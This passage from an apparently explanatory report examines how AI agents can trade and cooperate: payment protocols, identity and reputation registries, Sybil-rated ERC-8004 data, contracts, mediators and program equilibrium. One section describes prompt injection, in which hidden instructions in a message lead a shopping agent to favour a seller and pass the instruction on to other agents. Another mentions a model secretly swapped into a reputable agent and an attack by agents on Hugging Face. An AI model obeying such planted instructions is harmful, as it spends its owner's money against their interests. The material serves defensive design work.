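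With x402, the server withholds what it is selling until the agent pays. This protects the seller and leaves the buyer with the risk, but small payments can keep that risk low. An agent that buys the translation page by page, at $5 a page, can stop after a bad first page and lose $5 instead of the $200 it could lose by paying in advance. A seller that wants the other 39 payments has a reason to do honest work. But the agent still has to recognise a bad page, and nothing in the payment stops the seller from cheating on the last page.

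### Spam, hostile instructions and owners' interests

Open channels also make it easier to send agents unwanted messages. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could broadcast spam and that scammers could use an addressing system to find particular targets. How serious these problems become will depend on countermeasures, such as letting agents block senders.

A more serious weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A language model receives both its user's instructions and a stranger's message as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A message might instruct a shopping agent to buy from a certain seller and to repeat the instruction in every message it sends. If the agent obeys, the next agent receives the instruction from a partner it may trust. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment, *Prompt Infection*, which showed that such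 instructions can spread through a network of agents from a single entry point. They recommend labelling each message with its origin and filtering text from other agents more strictly. How to guarantee that messages contain no such instructions is an open research question, according to Chan and colleagues.

A standard message format does little against this attack, since a text field can still contain a hostile instruction. Agora may be especially exposed, because its agents read documents from strangers and write programs based on them. The hash shows that nobody has changed the document, but not that the document is safe. Under AP2, a hijacked agent can spend only within the limits that the user signed, which caps the loss but doesn't prevent the hijacking. With MCP, a compromised tool can also give an agent false prices or carry out a different transaction from the one the agent requested,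 so Mao and colleagues conclude that an agent is only as secure as its weakest tool.

Those who design a protocol can also design it to favour themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of a business that depends on advertising and prefers a protocol in which agents cannot easily block advertisements from other agents. Moving A2A and x402 into foundations reduces the power of Google and Coinbase to do this alone, but gives less protection against designs that benefit most members at the expense of outsiders. The leading members of the x402 Foundation are mainly payment, technology and cryptocurrency companies, which could all gain from rules that increase the volume of payments.

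### How much each protocol adds to what an agent can do

None of these sources compares agents before, during and after they use a protocol, so any ranking by system capability has to rest on the protocols' designs. AP2 adds little skill, but it lets an agent complete purchases while its user is away. Because its mandates impose limits, an agent using AP2 may be able to do less than one given a card number. x402 lets an agent buy data and computing power without waiting for a person to open an account. That could matter a great deal to an agent working alone, though the fall in transactions suggests that few agents depended on it in early 2026.

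Agora mainly makes it cheaper for agents to do what they can already do. At the costs in the 100-agent demonstration, the same budget would cover nearly five times as many requests, which matters if money limits the agent.

A2A could add much more, because an agent that cannot translate can hire one that can. When the agents serve the same company, finding a suitable agent may be most of the problem, so A2A may deliver most of this benefit. Between strangers, the benefit depends on whether the hired agent does the work, and A2A does not ensure that it will.

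Of the four protocols, MCP probably adds the most to what an agent can do, since it can connect the agent to almost any tool or data source. Programmers could build many of these connections by hand, so part of MCP's contribution is making them easier to build. It is also the hardest of the four to defend as a way to advance cooperation without capability, because most of what an agent gains from a search engine or a database has nothing to do with keeping promises to other agents.

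## Agent identity and reputation

Identity systems come closer than MCP to supporting cooperation and little else, because a good record doesn't give an agent new skills. They let a buyer's agent find out whether a seller cheated its last customer, and let a cheated customer find someone to hold responsible.

### Binding, certification and IDs

In the translation deal, the buyer might want to know who is responsible for the seller's agent, how that agent works, and whether it is the same agent that did good work last month. Identity binding addresses the first question, certification the second, and agent IDs the third.

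Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. The authorities can look up a car's owner from its licence plate, for example, but other drivers can't. Agents are not legal persons, so a buyer who wants compensation needs a person or company to claim it from.

A certificate makes a claim about an agent, for example that a human reviews its actions or that it deletes confidential text after use. The certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. Sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from a seal.

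An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, with its own user, memory, tools and history. Two users can run the same model in the same software while only one uses it to cheat. The ID can carry certificates and a link to the owner. It can also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces doesn't hide who started it. A login token for a single website can't do this because other websites don't recognise it.

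### Copies, forks and swapped models

It is less clear what an agent's name refers to than a person's, because software isn't tied to one body. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) distinguishes several things an owner can do with an agent, including restarting it, moving it to another server, copying it and forking it into a separately controlled agent. A restart or a move can leave one agent with one history. But if the owner copies the agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same identifier, and if the files include the agent's signing key, both can sign messages as the original. If owners merge an agent that has a good record with one that has a bad record, it is unclear which record the merged agent should have.

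The opposite problem is a name that stays the same while the agent behind it changes. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived identities, can record that actions before and after a move belong to the same identity, but it doesn't establish whether the model, memory or behaviour is still the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fraudster could build a good reputation with an honest model and then secretly replace it with a malicious one. The paper proposes four layers of protection: a fingerprint of the model, a comparison of the agent's behaviour with what that model should do, a cryptographic identifier, and time-limited permission from a responsible human. The behavioural check is the layer that would expose a swap, though a replacement that behaves normally until a valuable deal comes along could presumably pass it.

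A single reputation score cannot do well at both deterring cheating and predicting the quality of an agent's work, because a change of model affects the two uses differently. A record meant to deter cheating should follow the owner, who takes the profit and chooses the model, so that the owner can't escape a bad record by changing the model. Predicting the quality of a translation requires a record that follows the model and its software, and a major update makes that record out of date.

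### The August 2026 proposal

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an ID system for AI agents that participants designed at a workshop on agent infrastructure on 8 and 9 August 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hosted the workshop with Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Part of the motivation for the ID system was an attack by AI agents that summer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, but those behind a later attack could be harder to trace.

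An owner would register an agent with a third party and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little by itself, but the registry could connect it to a legal person. The owner could also register an agent profile, which would list the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone, what the agent is permitted to do and who gave it permission.

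Identity checks would be optional and would depend on the risk. In a low-value deal, the other party could ignore identity. In a more valuable one, it could confirm that an identifier exists, and for a large transfer it could ask the registry for parts of the profile, such as proof of authority to spend the money. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and disclose it only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin with existing standards and would need no new law or public body. They also want the system to track each agent's ancestry and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. They do not specify how to meet these requirements.

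### When a good name is worth keeping

Identity supports cooperation because it lets others respond to an agent's past behavior. Suppose that after each trade, the two agents in the translation deal have a probability δ of trading again. Each is honest until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later trade.

An agent that stays honest gets 2 in every round. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), so honesty is worth 2/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats gets 3 now and 1 in each later round. It can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so cheating is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

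2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating is unprofitable only if the expected number of later rounds is at least one.

This can also work when an agent meets a stranger in each round. The threshold is the same as for two agents that meet repeatedly, provided every future partner can see an agent's record and refuses to deal honestly with a cheat.

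If the cheat can discard its name and return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts, it gets 3 instead of 2 and loses nothing later, so it can cheat again in the next round under another name. If a new identity costs *c*, the agent gains 1 each time it cheats and then pays *c* if there is another round. This deters cheating only if δ*c* is at least 1. A new identity must therefore cost at least 1 if another round is certain, and more if the game may end. With a 90% chance of another round, the minimum is about 1.11.

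These calculations assume one deal at a time, but copies of an agent can make many deals at once. With the same 90% chance of another round, an honest agent expects nine later rounds, so a bad reputation would lose it 9. An owner who copied the agent and cheated ten trusting buyers simultaneously would gain 10. A market that relies on reputation must therefore also limit how much business an agent can do on one record at once.

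*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a better and longer record attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose but also more to steal. In the model, the agent cheats when what it can take is worth more than the future business it would lose plus the cost of starting again. That cost includes everything it takes to win customers back, which can be far more than the price of a new name. A stake that the agent forfeits for misconduct makes cheating less attractive but honest work more expensive.

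### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the same weakness on the early internet, where a user of eBay or a support forum could escape a bad reputation by signing up again. In their model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Every payoff is 1 lower than in the translation deal, which leaves the incentives unchanged. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. When nobody can change names, full cooperation is stable as long as no more than half the players are replaced each round, the same one-half threshold as before.

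Cooperation survives when agents can change names freely, but newcomers bear the losses. In the best arrangement that Friedman and Resnick found, newcomers deal honestly with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. These losses are the newcomer's "dues". An established player who cheats at any other time has to take a new name and bear these losses again, which discourages such cheating.

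The dues also fall on honest newcomers, because if the market trusted all newcomers from the start, cheats could pose as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues. With the translation deal's payoffs, the average payoff falls from 2 per round to about 1.95 if 10% of players leave each round, and to about 1.86 if 25% leave. The proof only covers turnover below 30%, and a market full of agents that exist for a single task could have much higher turnover.

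Charging for each new name avoids the need to mistreat newcomers, but one fee rarely suits everyone. A user who wants a single translation gains 1 from an honest exchange, so a fee of 1.11 would keep that user away. Friedman and Resnick also consider players who differ in wealth. A fee high enough to deter rich players will shut out poorer ones.

Their model also assumes that everyone can see an accurate history of what each name has done. They set aside whether players report one another's conduct truthfully, which has been the main problem in the first large registries for AI agents.

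### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and publishing feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it. The first registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files these records linked to, the transaction fees, and payments made through x402. The data cover about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

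| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
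| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. At least 85% of the entries on each blockchain did not offer a service that another agent could find and use. Some placeholders may be harmless, since a developer can reserve a name before launching an agent, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers.

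Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Evidence is optional, so its absence doesn't prove that no deal took place. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses for payments in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% had, counting payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review.

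A Sybil attack uses many false identities to gain influence or escape a bad record. To look for signs of such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a funding source. This test could flag independent people whose wallets were funded by the same company. But the largest groups of flagged reviewers also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than separate customers. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Chain.

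False ratings are also cheap. Among ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, one extra score of 100 was enough to lift the median agent above 90. Submitting that score on Base costs about $0.003, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. The registries also accept numbers far outside any normal scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

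ERC-8004's designers warn that a raw average of ratings is open to Sybil attacks, and they expect other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores. This plan depends on a reputation system for reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist. They did not establish whether anyone had lost money because of a false rating.

A new identity must cost more than a seller gains by cheating, and that cost includes reputation as well as registration, because the seller needs a name that others trust. A registry can therefore charge for names and still fail if ratings are cheap. Suppose a seller could gain $100 by delivering a worthless translation of the $200 manual. It could then register again and, on Base, buy twenty false ratings for about five cents. Unless registration costs nearly $100, the threat of a bad review will not deter the seller.

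### Making reputation expensive to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard but have not tested them. One is to replace the average rating with the median, so that a single extreme rating has little effect. An attacker needs about half the ratings to control a median, so this change would help on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers supplied 41% of the ratings, but not on Base, where they supplied 93%.

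Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring proof of payment with each rating. This would stop reviewers who have never bought anything, but a fraudster with two wallets can pay one from the other and lose only the transaction fees. They also suggest limiting the combined influence of wallets funded from the same source, and making reviewers stake money that they lose if a rating turns out to be false. The limit only works if linked wallets can be detected, which becomes harder once fraudsters know how it is done, and staking requires someone to settle disputes over whether a rating is false.

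*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead lets trust pass only along links between agents, each with a limit. Suppose two honest agents have each extended $10 of trust to a fraudster's agent. A buyer's payment has to follow a chain of links with enough unused trust to cover it, so honest buyers can have at most $20 in total at risk with the fraudster at any time. Creating a thousand more agents that extend one another unlimited trust doesn't raise that limit, because every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two original links.

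While a deal is open, its payment ties up trust along the route, so several copies of an agent cannot draw on the same trust at once. Good feedback from the buyer releases that trust and adds a direct link to the seller for the amount paid, while bad feedback destroys it. A new seller can get its first link by paying a designated honest agent a fee equal to the trust the seller receives. The price of a new identity therefore rises with the amount its owner can steal, as the threshold requires.

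Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions, to which they added up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, which added up everyone's positive feedback, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities, but under AgentValve it did not grow. Approving a payment between parties with a direct link cost $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $200 manual but not for a dictionary lookup.

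The protection depends entirely on the honesty of the designated agents. It caps only the money at risk at one moment, so losses can still add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a bad translation before the deadline, the system treats the feedback as neutral and restores the trust, so the seller can repeat the fraud. A patient fraudster can also earn larger links through honest work.

AgentValve also blocks many legitimate deals when the trust network is sparse. On the Ethereum data, it could route only 41% to 50% of sampled payments at its more permissive settings, and 44% were impossible at any setting because too little trust connected the two sides. On larger and denser simulated networks, it could route nearly all of them. A young market would therefore have to refuse many honest strangers, which is a harsher form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

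### Accountability and privacy

Tying each agent to a verified person would make it hard to start over under a new identity, without needing a fee or a web of trust, but it would also reduce anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that this can discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk of having their personal details published. Attackers could also use logs of agents' activity to learn which agents handle valuable business and which websites they visit, and then plant hostile instructions on those sites.

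The workshop proposes keeping owners' names hidden from trading partners and letting a registry reveal them when the law requires it. This protects people from one another better than it protects them from the registry, which still records who owns each agent. A leak or an abusive government could expose everyone in it. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request such information, and on what grounds.

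The proposal's pairwise identifiers may also make reputations harder to establish. In established sign-in standards, "pairwise" means that a user has a different identifier for each service, so services cannot link their records of that user. If agents' identifiers work this way, two buyers cheated by the same seller will not know it was the same one. The registry would have to connect their complaints itself, or give each agent one identifier for the whole market.

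Friedman and Resnick proposed a version of the second option in 2001 in which even the issuer doesn't know who owns a name. Each person gets one "once-in-a-lifetime" name for each market. They explain the cryptography by analogy with carbon paper. A user writes a chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The user then has a certified name that the issuer has never seen. Other users distrust anyone without such a name, so a cheat cannot profit by starting again under a new one.

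This design preserves reputation and privacy but gives up legal recourse, because nobody can connect the name to a person. It would suit markets where no single fraud would earn a seller more than its reputation is worth. For larger sums, buyers need either a stake the seller can lose or a registry that can identify the owner. The workshop's tiered checks would allow this division, requiring no identification for a $5 page and a verified owner for a large bank transfer.

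Someone must also decide how much of the internet each name covers. A single name for the whole internet would make a bad record hard to escape, but it would also connect a person's comments in an alcoholics' support group to everything else they do. Using a different name on each website would protect that person, but it would let a cheat start again on another site. For agents, either limit would have to apply to the owner, who could otherwise get a thousand names by making a thousand agents. Even then, a fraudster could pay other people to register on their behalf. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend out their true identity, and how well either design works for agents depends largely on whether they were right.

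## Binding promises: contracts, mediators and commitment registries

The prospect of a bad record deters an agent from cheating only if the agent expects enough future business. A binding promise can also work in a single deal between strangers, because it either removes the option to cheat or penalizes cheating immediately.

### Four kinds of commitment

A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several agents agree. It is unconditional if it fixes the agent's action in advance, and conditional if the action depends on what others do. In the translation deal from the first section, two honest agents get 2 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a lone cheat gets 3 while its victim gets 0.

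| Commitment | Example in the translation deal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, unconditional | The seller binds itself to honest work | Fails, because the buyer can cheat and get 3 |
| Unilateral, conditional | The seller binds itself to honest work if and only if the buyer is honest | Works if the promise can respond to what the buyer does |
| Multilateral, unconditional | Both bind themselves to honesty in an agreement that starts only when both have signed | Works |
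| Multilateral, conditional | Both accept a rule that makes a cheat pay the other side | Works if the payment is large enough |

The joint agreement to be honest works because signing it is safe. An agent that signs gets 2 if the other signs too. If the other refuses, the agreement doesn't take effect, and the agent can still cheat and get 1, as it would have done anyway. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact protects its members in the same way. Each participating US state has passed a law that gives its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but the laws take effect only once states with a majority of the electors have joined.

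A conditional promise by one side is hard to arrange in the translation deal because each agent sends its goods before it can check the other's. The seller therefore can't make its promise depend on what the buyer sends. Either a mediator has to act for both agents, or the seller's promise has to depend on a commitment the buyer has published in a registry.

Tewolde and colleagues also explain why some common devices fail in social dilemmas. Cheating is still the better choice when one player visibly moves first or when a third party only recommends actions, just as it is when the players only talk.

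### A contract that moves money

Suppose both agents accept a contract under which a cheat pays the other side an amount *t*. If both cheat, the two payments cancel out. When the seller is honest, the buyer gets 2 by being honest and 3 − *t* by cheating. When the seller cheats, the buyer gets *t* by being honest and 1 by cheating. Honesty is better in both cases if *t* is greater than 1, and the same holds for the seller. With *t* = 1.5, the penalty used in the first section, the payoffs are:

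| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is honest | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Buyer cheats | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The same idea extends to larger groups. Imagine three translation companies whose agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a shared glossary. Each contributed unit creates 1.5 units of value, which the three companies share equally. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, so each agent does better by keeping its unit. Yet each would end up with 1.5 if everyone contributed and only 1 if nobody did. In the contract that Tewolde and colleagues use for their proof, each contributor collects a payment *M* from each of the others. Contributing then brings in an extra 2*M*, which outweighs the loss of 0.5 if *M* is above 0.25. When all three contribute, the payments cancel out.

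Contracts can also divide the gains in ways the original deal did not allow. This is useful when one side bears most of the cost, but it also lets a strong bargainer take nearly all of them. In the translation deal, an agent could offer a contract under which both sides are honest and the other side also pays it 0.99. The other side would have a reason to accept, because it would end with 1.01 instead of the 1 it gets with no contract. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which one learning agent proposed contracts that left the others almost none of the gain.

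Payments also need something that both sides value. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item its owner is emotionally attached to. The owner loses more by handing it over than the recipient gains, so it makes a poor currency.

### Binding offers by each side alone

Instead of signing a joint contract, each agent can publish a binding offer of its own, such as a payment to the other side for honest work. This works when only one side needs persuading. For example, an agent may have to choose between a task worth 1 to itself and a task worth nothing to itself but 10 to another party. If the other party binds itself to pay 5 for the second task, the agent will do it, and both end with 5.

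In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), all players can make binding offers of this kind before the game starts. The result is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracting costs nothing. Tewolde and colleagues cite the paper as showing that such offers do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

However, an agent can pay for the other side's honesty and still cheat. Suppose a lone cheat in the translation deal got 3.5 instead of 3. The buyer could offer the seller 1.01 for honest work and make its own cheating certain by promising the seller a ruinous sum if the buyer itself dealt honestly. The seller would then get 1.01 for honest work and 1 for cheating, so it would be honest, and the buyer would end with 2.49. Mutual honesty creates only 4 in total, so at least one side gets no more than 2 from it and would do better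 by changing its offer in this way. The other side's offer cannot prevent this change, so no pair of offers that leads to mutual honesty is stable.

At the original payoff of 3, the buyer would earn just under 2 from its scheme. Both sides could then keep offering exactly 1, but those offers would leave both agents indifferent between honesty and cheating. A contract that needs everyone's acceptance is more stable, because neither agent can change the terms alone. Later researchers have therefore studied payments that take effect only if accepted, or that players build up in small steps.

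### A mediator that acts for both sides

Agents can delegate their decisions to a mediator, a third party that follows a rule it has published in advance. In the translation deal, the rule could be to deal honestly for both agents if both delegate, and to cheat on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what one agent gets.

| This agent | Other delegates | Other is honest on its own | Other cheats on its own |
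|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Is honest on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheats on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An agent always gets more by delegating than by dealing honestly on its own. It never gets less than it would by cheating on its own, and it gets more when the other agent also delegates. If the mediator instead dealt honestly when only one agent delegated, that agent would get 0 whenever the other cheated, and delegating would no longer be safe.

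Choosing a mediator's rule is harder in larger groups. In the glossary example, the mediator could contribute on the agents' behalf only if all three delegate, but then one faulty agent that failed to delegate would deprive the other two of the glossary. If the mediator still contributed for the remaining two, an agent that stayed out would get 2 instead of 1.5, so each agent would have a reason to stay out.

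Unlike a contract, a mediator needs no payments between the agents, and nobody has to work out afterwards who cheated. But it must be able to carry out the decision. A navigation service can choose routes for the drivers who use it, but a mediator for the translation deal would have to hold the credits and check the translations, which would make it a form of escrow. The agents must also trust the mediator to follow its published rule. Sun and colleagues point to antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning about relying on one powerful coordinator, even one with a long-term reputation to protect.

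### Commitment registries and program equilibrium

A commitment registry is a shared record where agents publish commitments that others can check and rely on. An agent reads the other side's entry before acting, and software attached to the registry can carry out what each entry requires.

If two agents both publish the obvious rule in a commitment registry, "I will be honest if and only if you are", their rules don't determine what happens, because both are satisfied whether both agents are honest or both cheat. One solution is to make each rule depend on the other agent's published rule instead of its action.

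The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this approach in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the simplest example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both agents in the translation deal submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one agent submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the agent that switched gets at most 1.

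Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the translation deal that lowest payoff is 1, because an agent that cheats always gets at least that much. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, proved a similar result for conditional commitments in general in two-player games. Their model avoids the circularity of "if and only if you are", and it keeps commitment voluntary, because each player can still play the original game without committing.

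These results cover unfair deals as well as fair ones. Two agents could commit to an arrangement in which the seller is always honest and the buyer cheats at random one time in four. The buyer would average 2.25 and the seller 1.5, so both would do better than without any commitment. A registry makes such a deal enforceable but gives the agents no reason to prefer an equal one. Cooperation can also fail even with a registry. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that programs that ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the original game are still in equilibrium, so two programs that always cheat remain a possible outcome.

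CliqueBot is also too fragile for agents from different companies, because an extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would make them cheat each other. Researchers have proposed programs that check the other program's behavior instead of its exact text.

One type of program, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which you can prove a statement if you can prove that a proof of it would make it true. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists and each program can find it.

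Another type runs the other player's program and copies its choice. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates outright with a small probability ε, without running a simulation. If ε is 5%, the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. An agent that always cheats gets 3 in 5% of deals and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2. The method assumes that a program can't tell a simulation from a real deal. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real deal. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit unless the programs coordinate them.

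### What an AI agent could usefully publish

Reading a program reveals much less when the program is a large trained network. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might make promises, argues that modern systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains. It notes that researchers still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons. An agent could also change something relevant in its surroundings before letting others inspect it.

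The essay considers using a far more capable system to verify everyone's intentions, or passing trust along a chain, so that if A can check B and B can check C, A and C may be able to deal through B. Both options require someone to predict what a complex system will do. A simpler approach is for the agent to publish its promise as a short rule in ordinary code, which the registry's software would carry out even if the model's decision later changed. The other side would then need to understand only the rule.

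Language models also promise things that their systems lack the tools or abilities to do, and a registry should not accept these promises as written. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines such cases. For instance, an agent with no memory between conversations might promise to check on an order tomorrow. A registry could reject that promise unless the entry linked to software that could perform the task.

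Models are also unreliable at judging who can cancel a promise. In the simulated workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models reinstated a promise when a bystander told them to. A registry would therefore need to record who benefits from each promise and accept a release only from that party.

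Publishing a rule helps only if the agents have the facts they need to agree on one. Suppose only the seller knows what the translation will cost it, and only the buyer knows what it is worth. Each may hide its figure to get a better price, so they may miss a deal that would benefit both. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes a device that reveals one agent's private information only if the other meets a condition, such as revealing its own. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, agents with this device can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

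### The general theorem and its main caveat

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can each sustain an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The theorem does not cover registries. The new equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player gains by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play would not normally reach. The equilibrium therefore cannot depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

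In the proof for each mechanism, the players do their part in the better outcome as long as everyone else does, and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. With a mediator or contract, they propose the terms that produce the better outcome, approve only those terms, and play the old equilibrium if the group chooses anything else. The threat of returning to the old equilibrium is credible because no player gains by deviating from it alone.

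Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, at least one half in the translation deal. Reputation also requires detailed records. In the proof, an agent's label changes from good to bad if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good, but it can cheat a bad partner and keep its good label. Someone who sees only that an agent cheated can't tell whether it deserves punishment or was punishing a bad partner, so the records must also cover the partner's history and the history of that partner's partners. With less information, the theorem guarantees only an ordinary equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would not carry out.

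The main caveat is that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If the other agent is going to reject every contract and defect, accepting one has no effect.

Some mechanisms make this bad equilibrium easier to escape than others. Suppose an agent thinks the other agent will delegate to the mediator with probability *p* and will otherwise cheat. Delegating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, while cheating is worth 1. Delegating is therefore better whenever using the mediator costs less than *p*. If the mediator is free, any chance that the other agent will delegate is enough. The same calculation applies to accepting a contract with *t* above 1.

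When agents trade repeatedly, one of them has to risk being honest first. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another trade. Against a partner that stays honest until someone cheats it, honesty is worth 20 and cheating 12, a gain of 8 for honesty. Against a partner that always cheats, one honest trade loses 1. So starting honestly is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the first kind of partner is above one in nine.

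These calculations assume that a suitable contract or mediator already exists. Tewolde and colleagues consider the critical task to be finding good terms, and the CoopEval experiments discussed later test whether language models can find them.

### Smart contracts

A contract between strangers' agents needs someone to enforce it, and a court may be too slow or expensive for a deal worth a few dollars. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. For the translation contract, each agent would first lock 1.5 in the program. If one cheated, the program would send that agent's 1.5 to the other. Neither agent could stop the payment by refusing to cooperate, unless the code allowed it.

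The program can read what is on the blockchain but can't check the quality of a translation, so it relies on a person or service, called an oracle, to report it. If the report is false, the program enforces the wrong result. In the translation deal, a seller that cheats without paying the penalty gets 3, compared with 2 for honest work, so it would gain by bribing the oracle with any amount below 1. The contract therefore deters the seller only if the oracle stands to lose at least 1 by lying. Sun and colleagues also distinguish a commitment's credibility from the truth of the information that people feed into it.

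Another weakness is that a blockchain's operators can influence the order in which it processes transactions. The operator that assembles the next batch can often see everyone's pending transactions, simulate their effects, and insert its own just before or after them. Suppose an agent submits an order for 100 credits at up to $1.10 each when the market price is $1. An operator could buy the credits first and sell them to the agent for $1.10 each, making about $10, even though the code ran exactly as written. Operators can also delay or leave out a transaction, which could make an agent miss a deadline.

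Auctions have a similar weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. An auctioneer that sees both bids can add a false one of $99 and collect $39 more. An agent that reveals its best terms to the system enforcing its promise may also give that system's operator a chance to exploit it.

Sun and colleagues describe two ways to make sure the system does what it should. It can produce a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program correctly, or others can monitor it and penalize a breach. In 2023, most systems used monitoring because proofs took a lot of computation. Proving the output of a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 10 to 20 times as much computation as running the network. But monitoring fails when a single breach can be worth far more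 than the penalty, and Sun and colleagues mention an attack that exploited this weakness and cost its victims $20 million.

### Proof-carrying contracts

Smart contracts mainly control assets and records on a blockchain, but AI agents also send documents, make bookings and use ordinary bank accounts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a system that blocks any such action unless the agent first proves that the action complies with the contract.

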